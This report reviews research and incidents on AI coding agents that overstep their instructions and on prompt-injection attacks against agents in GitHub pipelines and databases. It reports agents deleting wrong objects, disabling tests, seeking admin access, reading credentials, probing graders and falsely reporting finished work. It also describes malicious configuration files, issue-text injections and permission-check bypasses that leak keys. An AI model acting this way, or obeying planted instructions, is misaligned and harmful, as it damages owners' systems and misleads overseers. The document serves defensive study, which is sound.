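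### Guessing what the user meant

In the tidying task, the instruction doesn't cover the backup file, so the agent has to decide whether the file is rubbish. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) studies such gaps in operations work, which is closer to what production credentials are used for. Its 69 tasks include deleting old code branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

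Each task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the object, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. The correct action for each task stays the same. A program compares the system before and after each run and counts an overstep if the agent touched the wrong object or did something broader than the task needed.

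Ji and colleagues ran the prompts through five combinations of harness and model, with confirmation switched off. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and the harnesses were Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which is the paper's headline figure, and in 27.0–46.3% of all scored runs. In most of the other runs, the agent asked a question, declined or stopped at a plan.

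Unclear targets caused the most harm. When the prompt named the object in full, agents did exactly what was asked in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the prompt used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several objects, this fell to 8.6%, and agents affected a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Ji and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agent picks a plausible object from those it finds nearby and acts on it without checking. The PocketOS agent described making this kind of guess in its written explanation.

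Suppose a Pellow engineer asks the agent to delete the old bookings snapshot, but there are two. A colleague would probably ask which one she meant. The agents in this study sometimes asked too, but the possible consequences barely affected whether they went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones.

Once agents acted, how often they went too far depended heavily on the kind of system. They did so in 16.0% of runs on pipeline and release tasks, 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks, and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks. In the last two groups, the agent often has to edit a shared setting, such as a traffic route, which affects more than the object in the request. The 77.2% figure is the least reliable. It rests on three tasks according to the paper's discussion of its limits, but the paper's task list shows seven.

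The study's main weakness is that each task had only one accepted answer, so an agent that took a sensible alternative could fail. The study also used imitations of some services, including Kubernetes. The results for the two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, may not apply to the larger models that companies use.

### When the result looks fine

A wrong guess can easily go unnoticed if the task appears to be finished. After the tidying job, a test that checks only whether the disposable files are gone will pass, even though the credentials are gone too. People may not discover the loss until months later, when someone needs the credentials.

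*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested 18 pairings of harness and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a database or repairing a storage cluster, with three attempts at each. The agents had full administrator rights. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked again and 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, though these came from just two of the tasks.

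One task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a central registry. Some agents fixed the mismatch but made another machine unreachable. Someone who checked only the registry would have called this a success.

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs for dangerous commands. Logs were available for 515 attempts and contained 16,511 commands, of which 27 were flagged. In 22 of these, agents were trying to find out how the benchmark would grade their work. One ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution. Three commands were destructive. They included deleting live data from a Cassandra database and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its cluster. The other two switched off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, across seven machines to get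 around one faulty profile. So at most five of the 515 attempts, or about 1%, contained a flagged command that was destructive or bypassed a safeguard.

The real share is probably higher. The researchers kept only the positive findings, so an attempt without a flag was not necessarily reviewed and found safe. Coverage was also uneven, with logs for only one of the 36 attempts by one Gemini model. The review also missed harm from commands that look harmless. In the database recovery task, opening the database before copying its log can discard information needed for the recovery. The agent made this mistake at least once in 13 of the 18 pairings, but the review flagged any destructive command in only two.

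### What blocked agents try

Agents can also overstep when they know what the user wants but cannot do it. In *Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and broke the environment in 12 ways. Six of the faults needed outside help to fix, such as a source folder that only an administrator could change. They tested eight models over 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

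For each run, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it could not fix the fault itself. Agents reached this point in 98.6% of the runs with lasting faults, usually within about eight steps. Yet a third of the runs used all 80 steps.

By the fifth step of one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had tried to edit a file, seen that the folder belonged to the administrator and failed to change the permissions. This was enough evidence that it lacked permission to make the edit, but it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access and read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test.

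Chen and colleagues counted five kinds of unsafe request: guessing credentials, reading protected credentials, and three kinds of tampering with tests. When agents had no dedicated way to ask for help, 3.89% of the runs with lasting faults contained at least one such request after the agent had enough evidence. The researchers detected none before that point. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 18.0%, and no other model exceeded 4.2%. The 3.89% combines all five kinds and includes requests that the system refused, so at most 3.89% of these runs included an attempt to read credentials, and successful reads must have been rarer still.

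The researchers blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they compared finished models without varying the training. Kaya and colleagues' small models did something similar with the planted superuser password.

### What developers complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of ordinary work that developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. The sessions covered 1,639 code repositories and several products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.4 searched each conversation for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, which left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of 200.

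The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of these episodes, which is about 1,640 episodes, or eight for every hundred sessions. Many were trivial. For example, one developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, when the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

In 90.5% of all episodes, the only harm was lost effort or trust. In 1,361 episodes the agent damaged something that was easy to restore, and in 11 the damage was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, the agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another it rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

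Another of the 11 involved Cognito, Amazon's service for managing user accounts. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent made a change to the Terraform configuration that recreated the user directory, and the developer said this had destroyed existing users' data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the directory again. The developer reverted the code, manually recovered the lost data and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan.

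Tang and colleagues classed this as breaking a developer's constraint, a category that covers 38.3% of episodes, rather than going beyond the request. The 10.2% figure therefore leaves out some of the cases that matter most for production systems. But adding the two figures would exaggerate the problem, because the larger category also includes minor disobedience, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to.

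The number 11 is also uncertain. GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched human experts' in only 64% of a sample. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of episodes with hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, which could be as many as about 300 cases across all the episodes.

The study could only count problems that a developer noticed and mentioned in the conversation. Agents made problems harder to notice, since 22.6% of the episodes involved a false report about the agent's own work. One agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer then got an error about a missing database column. If a developer never opened the part of the system that an agent had broken, the session would look like a success.

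### Do better models, instructions or harnesses help?

More capable models do not reliably overstep less. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at ordinary repairs but made unsafe requests in 4.1% of the runs with lasting faults. The two Qwen models were the weakest and made no such requests, because they tended to give up and report their work as unverified. In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both fully correct runs (36.8%) and overstepping (46.3%). It acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question, which gave it more chances to succeed or overstep.

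There are some signs of progress. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, developers made fewer objections per message as the months passed, although a growing share of those objections concerned broken constraints and false reports. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But Sol, which emptied Bruno Lemos's database, had known problems, and the comparison doesn't show how often Astra takes such actions.

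Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. The article treats Sol as a cybersecurity model, so the 48% probably comes from security tests rather than database work. Socket, which sells security products, adds that the launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. OpenAI's system card for Astra does describe those tests.

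Clearer instructions help most when they name the object. Ji and colleagues found a large effect, though agents that acted still did something too broad 31.4% of the time even when the instructions named the object in full. A general statement of what the agent may do has a less certain effect. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they included such a statement. In Claude Code, removing it raised the overeager rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6.

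In the full set of 500 scenarios, which varied four other features as well, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Results also varied between versions of the smaller set. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs in one version and 6.6% in another. It would still be reasonable to write down the limits of a task, since this takes little effort, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it.

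Findings about harnesses differ between studies. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands asking before it continues, but they did not test that feature separately from the rest of the program. OpenHands also completed a slightly higher share of the tasks than the other harnesses, but it had ten minutes per run while the others had five, and the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

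Ji and colleagues found that the same model overstepped about equally often in different harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, but overstepped in 32.6% and 32.2% of runs, respectively. The researchers recommend a harness with a built-in tool for asking questions, but in their results the extra questions mostly replaced runs in which the agent would have stopped anyway or done the task correctly.

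Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing the harness can help. They added a tool for handing the task to a person and instructions to use it when a fault needed outside help. The share of runs with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, and the share that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents could already report unfinished work without the tool, so having a way to stop does not by itself explain the improvement. However, in ten runs an agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared if the agent had kept trying. The weakest Qwen model seldom used the tool.

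### From test rates to ordinary use

Most of these tests deliberately give the agent an opportunity to overstep. Qu and colleagues accepted a scenario only if a scripted careless agent would trigger more of its traps than a scripted careful one. Three quarters of Ji and colleagues' prompts leave the object at least partly unclear, and Chen and colleagues made the task impossible on purpose. This design is sensible because researchers would otherwise need a huge number of runs to see anything go wrong. However, the tests only measure how often an agent oversteps when it has an opportunity, and a company also needs to know how often such opportunities arise.

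The rate in ordinary use is roughly the share of tasks that give the agent an opportunity to overstep, multiplied by the share of those opportunities in which it does. If one in 200 of Pellow's tasks resembled Qu and colleagues' scenarios, and the agent overstepped in 10.8% of those, it would overstep about once in 1,850 tasks, or about once every five weeks at 50 tasks a day. If one task in 20 resembled the scenarios, it would overstep every three or four days. The 10.8% is a measurement, but the one in 200 and one in 20 are invented, and none of the studies measures the real share.

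The agents in these tests also worked unsupervised, whereas a developer may notice a mistake early and stop it. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, 91.5% of the visibly resolved problems were resolved only after the developer objected. However, a real company's systems are messier than a test container and may have more credentials where an agent can find them. Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but they also warn against using them to predict incidents where people approve the agent's actions. Since their tests had no such approval and used mostly vague prompts, the rates could just as well be too high for ordinary use.

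Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate in ordinary use. They found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one per 1,900. But they did not sort the sessions by what the agent could log in to, so the figure gives equal weight to an agent editing slides and an agent with a production credential, which could do far more damage.

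## How can an outsider take control of an agent in a deployment pipeline?

The agents in those experiments overstepped without encouragement, but in a deployment pipeline, outsiders can directly encourage an agent to overstep. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request in a public repository, and maintainers often use agents to read these because they don't have time to read them all themselves.

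Pellow keeps its main code private, so strangers can't post there. But suppose it publishes the availability calendar from its website as open-source software and has an agent review outside contributions. The agent is a potential confused deputy because it has to read whatever strangers send, and the machine it runs on holds a token for the repository and the key Pellow uses to pay for the model.

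### How this differs from an ordinary pipeline attack

In an ordinary pipeline attack, the attacker's code has to run on the job's machine. The attacker might put the code in a pull request that the pipeline builds and tests, or in an issue title that the pipeline pastes into a script, which then runs part of the title as a command. Maintainers know how to prevent both. On GitHub, they can use a trigger that withholds stored secrets from pull requests that come from forks, and they can pass an issue title to a script as plain data, which the script won't run.

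These defences work less well when the job contains an agent, because an attacker only has to supply text that the agent will act on. Google's pipeline for its Gemini CLI agent passed issue titles as data, but Daelman points out in *PromptPwnd* that the model still received the outsider's text and could follow instructions in it. Withholding stored secrets helps more, but Isbarov and colleagues note that the agent may still have a repository token.

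*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* describes two forms of the problem. In one, the agent misuses its own tools. In the other, the agent only writes an answer, but a later step in the pipeline uses it without checking it. In the paper's example, from OpenAI's Codex repository, an agent read each new issue and suggested labels, and a script then applied any labels it suggested. So taking away an agent's tools doesn't help much if a script with permissions acts on what the agent writes.

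The researchers ran an analysis program over the 13,392 workflows they had collected. It flagged 519, and they confirmed 496 (3.7% of the total) as exploitable. Of the flaws, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized reporting 187 of these and had heard back about 26, of which 24 were accepted or fixed. They counted a workflow as exploitable if a stranger's text could reach the agent and the agent, or a later step, could do something harmful, regardless of whether a particular model would follow instructions in that text.

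The same study also found that only 21 of 1,033 ready-made AI steps let the owner control who can trigger them. That 2% figure overstates the problem, because almost a third of the steps didn't use a language model and only 160 contained an agent.

### From a submitted message to a leaked key

Most published attacks follow the same path. An outsider posts an issue, comment or pull request, which starts a workflow. The harness copies the outsider's text into the prompt, or the agent fetches it with a tool. If the injection works, the agent follows the outsider's instructions using the job's credentials, and the harness permits this because the owner has allowed that kind of action.

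Sometimes the attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as approving a code change or making one. In other cases the attacker wants a credential, which the agent can leak through its normal replies. For example, an agent that can comment on an issue can post a key in a comment that anyone can read, so the attacker doesn't need a server to collect it.

An attacker can also read a public repository's workflow files to learn in advance which tools the agent has and where its output goes (Microsoft, 2026).

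### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these attacks. For each run, their program created a new public repository, installed a real agent workflow and submitted the attacker's issue or pull request. When the workflow finished, the program recorded what had happened and deleted the repository. They tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, and ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times.

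The researchers used the providers' published workflows and changed only the trigger for Google's. That workflow normally runs on a trigger that withholds secrets from forks. The researchers switched it to one that doesn't, an option Google documents with a security warning. A program checked for attacks that would leave a trace, such as a token in a comment. For attacks that succeeded if a reviewing agent missed a planted flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict.

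The attacks used two kinds of text. One was the description of a pull request or the body of an issue, which the harness passes to the model as material to work on. The other was the configuration file that a coding agent looks for in the repository, called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the product. It contains standing instructions in which the owner explains how the project works, and the harness gives it the same authority as instructions directly from the owner.

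When an agent reviews a pull request, the pipeline copies the proposed version of the project onto the job's machine, including any configuration file the contributor has added or changed. The agent then takes instructions from that file, even though it is part of the contribution it is reviewing. The harness presents an outsider's file exactly as it would present the owner's, so the model has no way to tell that the instructions came from an outsider.

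In one test, researchers submitted a pull request that added a security module with a subtle flaw. They included a configuration file with a statement that another team reviewed that kind of code. In its review, Claude commented only on matters unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same module without the file, Claude found the flaw.

The next table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It leaves out an attack on the owner's bill and two tests of Cline's agent.

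| Model | Description or issue text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in a pull request description or issue, but seven followed both attacks in a configuration file. The wording doesn't explain the difference. All three Gemini models produced Google's model key in every run when the request was in a configuration file, and in no run when the same request was in a pull request description. Rewording the attacks made no difference, at least with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten rewritten versions of each configuration-file attack worked,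 and all ten of each description attack failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had complied. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini in the test, complied with both. Isbarov and colleagues don't claim a trend from two attacks per model, and they can't say whether capability, training or something else made the difference. They didn't test later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

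The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked on Opus 4.7 and on an agent from every other provider. The attacker submits a very long pull request and asks for a lot of work. Each one cost the owner about $1.11 in model charges, compared with $0.32 if the agent refused, so a hundred of them would be a minor expense for Pellow, at most about $111.

The remaining successful attack was against Cline's agent, running GPT-4o mini. The workflow let anyone call the agent by mentioning it in a comment, and the agent listed the owner's private repositories where any reader of the issue could see them.

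On GitHub, every combination either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. Five runs is a small sample, though. Based on the paper's 95% intervals, an attack that failed all five times could still succeed in up to 43% of runs, and one that worked all five times could succeed in as few as 57%. A failed attack also doesn't show that a workflow is safe, because someone else may write a better attack.

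The researchers then moved two of the Claude Code attacks to GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, where people share AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on both platforms when placed in a configuration file. Both failed on GitLab when placed in a description, as they had on GitHub. But on Hugging Face, the attack that stole a token from a description worked all five times, and the one that manipulated a review worked once. The researchers guess that the Hugging Face agent may not separate the owner's instructions from the contributor's text. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't cover those companies' own agents.

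### Why simulators missed most of the attacks

Researchers usually test prompt injection in a simulator, which intercepts the agent's requests and returns made-up results. This is cheaper than running real workflows and puts no one's credentials at risk. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulators with their live results on 69 cases, of which 14 had succeeded and 55 had failed.

AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that succeeded in live tests and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14. They still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo (80% against 74%), because most of the attacks failed.

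The simulators missed attacks because they lack some of what a real machine contains. For example, GitHub's standard step for copying a project leaves the repository token on the job's machine unless the owner tells it not to. An agent that looks for the token in a simulator finds nothing, and the simulator records a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it allows some things that a real machine blocks, such as sending data to an outside server.

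The live tests also ruled out an outsider attack that had looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding instructions in the error log of a failed test, where a repair agent would read them. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the attack worked and the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks for a piece of information about forks that GitHub leaves out.

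The 69 cases combine ten tasks with several models and two kinds of job, so the 14 real successes come from at most ten distinct attacks. The simulators' designers did not intend them to imitate pipelines. Still, a company that relied on InjecAgent or ToolEmu to test its pipeline agent would have learned nothing about these attacks.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

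| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on the job's machine | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Refuse contributions from outsiders | 0 | 4 |
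| The three measures plus refusing outsiders | 0 | 3 |

Each of the nine attacks had already worked on at least one model, and the researchers kept the same pairings of attack and model for this test, so the 9 of 9 result with no defence isn't a success rate for attacks in general. An owner running Opus 4.7 would have started from a much better position.

Pellow should adopt the first measure today. It takes one line, caused no problems in the tests, and is good practice even in a pipeline without an agent. However, it protects only the repository token, and the attack on Google's model key still worked.

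The other two simple measures each block some legitimate work. Restricting commands broke the one ordinary task that needed them. The configuration files in these attacks were in Markdown, but removing Markdown files also removes the project's documentation, so the agent can't review changes to it. With all three measures in place, the two attacks that remained were the one on the owner's bill and one that used a pull request's description to persuade the agent not to report a flaw.

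Limiting an agent to giving advice stops it from merging malicious code. It did not stop the agent from leaking a credential or missing the flaw, either of which the researchers counted as a successful attack. A person still has to merge the change, but may well trust the agent's review when it reports no problems.

Refusing outsiders stopped every attack in the test, but it also removes the service the owner probably wanted. Pellow set up its agent to review strangers' changes to the calendar, so an agent that ignores strangers would have little to do there. Refusing outsiders also doesn't protect against a malicious configuration file that somebody has already merged. Requiring a maintainer's approval before each run similarly prevents harm by keeping the agent from starting, but once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before.

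The configuration file is the hardest part to fix because the agent has to treat it as authoritative to follow a project's real conventions. Vendors also keep adding places to put instructions. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's workflow supports custom tools written as code. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these, but a filter that removes only Markdown would let both through.

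### What earlier researchers found, and what vendors fixed

Daelman published PromptPwnd in December 2025 for Aikido, a company that sells security tools. In Google's Gemini CLI repository, an agent that sorted new issues held a repository token, a Gemini key and a Google Cloud token. Aikido's researchers made a private copy with test credentials and got the agent to write credentials into the text of an issue. Google fixed its workflow within four days of the report.

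Daelman also claims that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same weakness, but doesn't name them. He calls the work the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" of its kind in one place and "one of the first verified instances" in another. The second description is safer, particularly because the demonstration took place in a private copy.

He found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's ready-made steps were safer by default, because they ran only when someone with permission to change the repository triggered them. Owners can switch this check off. When it was off in Anthropic's step, Aikido could almost always obtain a privileged repository token. OpenAI's step has a second protection that the owner would also have to disable.

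In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published an attack he called Comment and Control. He confirmed that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which attackers send orders to a hijacked machine and retrieve data from it. The attack used GitHub as that channel, according to an excerpt of his post in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

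The table in VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists how the injected instructions reached each agent and how the secrets leaked. Anthropic's agent read the instructions in a pull request's title, Google's read them in issues and comments, and both leaked keys in a comment. GitHub's agent read them in an issue, partly in text hidden on the page, and leaked tokens in a code commit. Guan's main addition was to show that agents from three companies shared the weakness.

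All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* (VibecodedThis) reports that none published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard reference number for a known vulnerability. Many companies rely on advisories and CVE lists to learn what to update, so they would not have heard about these vulnerabilities.

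### Flaws in the check on who may start the agent

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that outsiders could get past Anthropic's default check, which had looked fairly solid after PromptPwnd. RyotaK, who works for the security testing company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later, and he published the details on 1 June.

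The check let through any GitHub App, a program that acts on GitHub under its own name. Any app can open an issue in any public repository, even if the repository's owner has not installed it. An attacker could therefore create an app, have it open an issue and reach an agent that was meant to serve only trusted people. Anthropic ran a workflow of this kind in the repository that holds the code of its ready-made step. An attacker who took control there could have changed the step, and the change would have spread to the repositories that used it.

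RyotaK also found a mistake in an example workflow that Anthropic had published and many repositories had copied. The workflow let anyone trigger the agent, a setting that Anthropic had called risky in its own documentation. The agent's token could only edit issues, but an attacker who stole it could rewrite an issue that a trusted person had opened. A second agent with much broader permissions would then read the altered issue. The issue would pass that agent's check, which was based on who had opened it.

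To fix the flaws, Anthropic blocked apps by default from starting the agent, stopped publishing a summary of the agent's work, removed credentials from the environment of the commands the agent runs, and made the agent ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started. It paid RyotaK $4,800. Attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfiguration before he published, and one attack in February led to an unauthorised release of Cline's package. He writes that he has reported around 50 other flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permissions, and he advises owners not to let untrusted users start the agent at all.

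Four days after RyotaK's article, Microsoft reported a gap in one of those protections. The harness ran the agent's commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed, but the tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox and could still reach the credentials. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers got the agent to reveal its model key, even though the model was trained not to print keys and GitHub scans for leaked ones. Microsoft told Anthropic on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the files involved.

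Microsoft isn't a neutral party, because it owns GitHub, sells security products and makes Copilot, which competes with Claude Code. But Anthropic did fix the flaw, and the report also describes attempted attacks by unknown people in public repositories, which the earlier reports mostly lacked. In one, somebody posted a request for "diagnostic telemetry" in a copy of a well-known documentation project. The agent prepared a pull request with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if merged. Microsoft thinks the person was using the copy to find out what worked.

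Microsoft's main advice is to follow the Agents Rule of Two, which says a workflow should do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, have access to secrets, or change things and communicate with the outside. This is harder than it sounds because, as RyotaK points out, Anthropic's step needs a secret key to call the model.

### Cloud credentials in the pipeline

*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, an undated survey by Wiz, which sells cloud security, reports the same mistake about apps that RyotaK found. It says the mistake also occurred in OpenAI's step when the owner had chosen to allow bots. The survey probably predates September 2026, since it counts about 12,000 public workflows using Anthropic's step, well under half of Isbarov and colleagues' figure for that month.

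Even a list of approved apps didn't always stop attackers. The steps compared only the app's name, so an attacker could register a listed name that nobody had taken. Many owners also allowed Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating software components, and an attacker could make it appear to be the author of someone else's pull request. In response, OpenAI let owners approve individual bots and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic clarified its documentation.

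Google's step and several others had no such check and left checking to the owner. For these, Wiz advises making the workflow confirm that the commenter belongs to the project.

For a company like Pellow, Wiz's finding about cloud logins matters more. Before an agent starts, a pipeline often runs a step that logs the job in to Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud and saves a temporary credential file on the machine. Wiz found that models handled the workflow's declared secrets very carefully but often didn't treat these files as sensitive. In its test, an outsider opened an issue requesting what looked like a routine inventory, and Gemini printed the contents of a Google Cloud credential file in the workflow's log. The agent's only task was to sort issues, but it had the cloud login because Google's step can use one to pay for the model.

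If the review job for Pellow's calendar logged in to the cloud to publish a demonstration page, a stranger's pull request could put the company's infrastructure at risk. Wiz recommends keeping cloud logins out of any workflow that contains an agent.

Private code can leak in a similar way. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that Noma, another security vendor, found in mid-2026. An outsider with no account in the organisation posted an issue in one of its public repositories, and the agent revealed data from the organisation's private repositories. In Pellow's case, an agent on the public calendar project could expose the main code if its token covered both.

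### Reports since August 2026

In September, researchers at AIR disclosed a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code, which makes exploiting it more like an ordinary attack. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that it affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents can install plugins, and a careful user can lock a plugin to a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never checked that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute another. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically.

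Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not fixed it when the article was published, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of patching it. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack works only if the plugin's code is hosted on a service that allows a certain kind of branch name, which GitHub does not. The article is mainly about employees' computers, but a pipeline that installs plugins the same way would presumably be exposed too.

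In October, the vendor Forever Security found a malicious configuration file on a customer's computer rather than in a pipeline, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, which Forever's software blocked. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking. In Forever's tests, Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, which handed over the user's login token about half the time.

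Forever's numbers come from its own tests, and the company sells the remedy. They still make GPT-5.4's good result in Isbarov and colleagues' experiment less reassuring, because that model also ran in Codex, where a differently written file can evidently work.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly, 2026) provides the first large count of real attempts. Nakibly, who works at the security company Radware and at the Technion in Israel, searched GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that addresses an AI but is invisible on the page. He found 2,281 examples, most of them harmless. A Japanese news report on the paper says that 67% were notes projects had left for their own agents (Head Topics, *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, "'Hidden text people can't see' on GitHub").

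Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items, so Pellow's calendar might never receive one. But the attackers targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code and run pipelines, and 44% of the attacks were in repositories belonging to large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The most common aim, also at 44%, was to steal credentials. The count leaves out attacks that weren't hidden, such as a polite request for an inventory, and it can't show how many of the 43 were researchers' tests.

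Nakibly also gave the 43 attacks to five models. Four never complied, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 8. Luna is a small, fast model of the kind that owners tend to pick for sorting large numbers of issues, the job that exposes an agent to the most text from strangers.

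## How can an outsider reach databases and cloud accounts through an agent?

Text from outsiders also reaches agents unconnected to a pipeline, through support tickets, emails and error reports. Some of these agents can log in to a database or a cloud account. An outsider can also get in by breaking into the company that supplies the agent.

An outsider can steer the agent into misusing its credentials, or steal the credentials and log in directly. Researchers have demonstrated steering several times, mostly on test systems they had set up. In two attacks on real companies, in July and August 2025, the attackers got in with credentials and didn't need to fool a model.

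### A support ticket and a powerful database login

Supabase hosts databases and publishes an MCP server that lets agents query them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis, in which a hypothetical business keeps its customers' support messages in the same database as its private data. An attacker posing as a customer files a ticket that contains instructions for an agent. Later, a developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the attacker's ticket, follows the instructions and copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

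Supabase's row-level security is meant to keep customers out of each other's data. The database's owner attaches rules to a table, and the database uses them to check whether the login making a request may see or change each row. At Pellow, a rule might let a customer read only her own bookings.

Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, describes three kinds of login in the demonstration. The customer's login could only create that customer's own tickets and messages. The support worker's login could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The agent used a special key that Supabase exempts from every row-level rule. When the agent requested the tokens, the database checked that key and allowed the request. The rules would have blocked the attacker from reading the tokens directly, and a support worker who fell for the same message couldn't have fetched them either.

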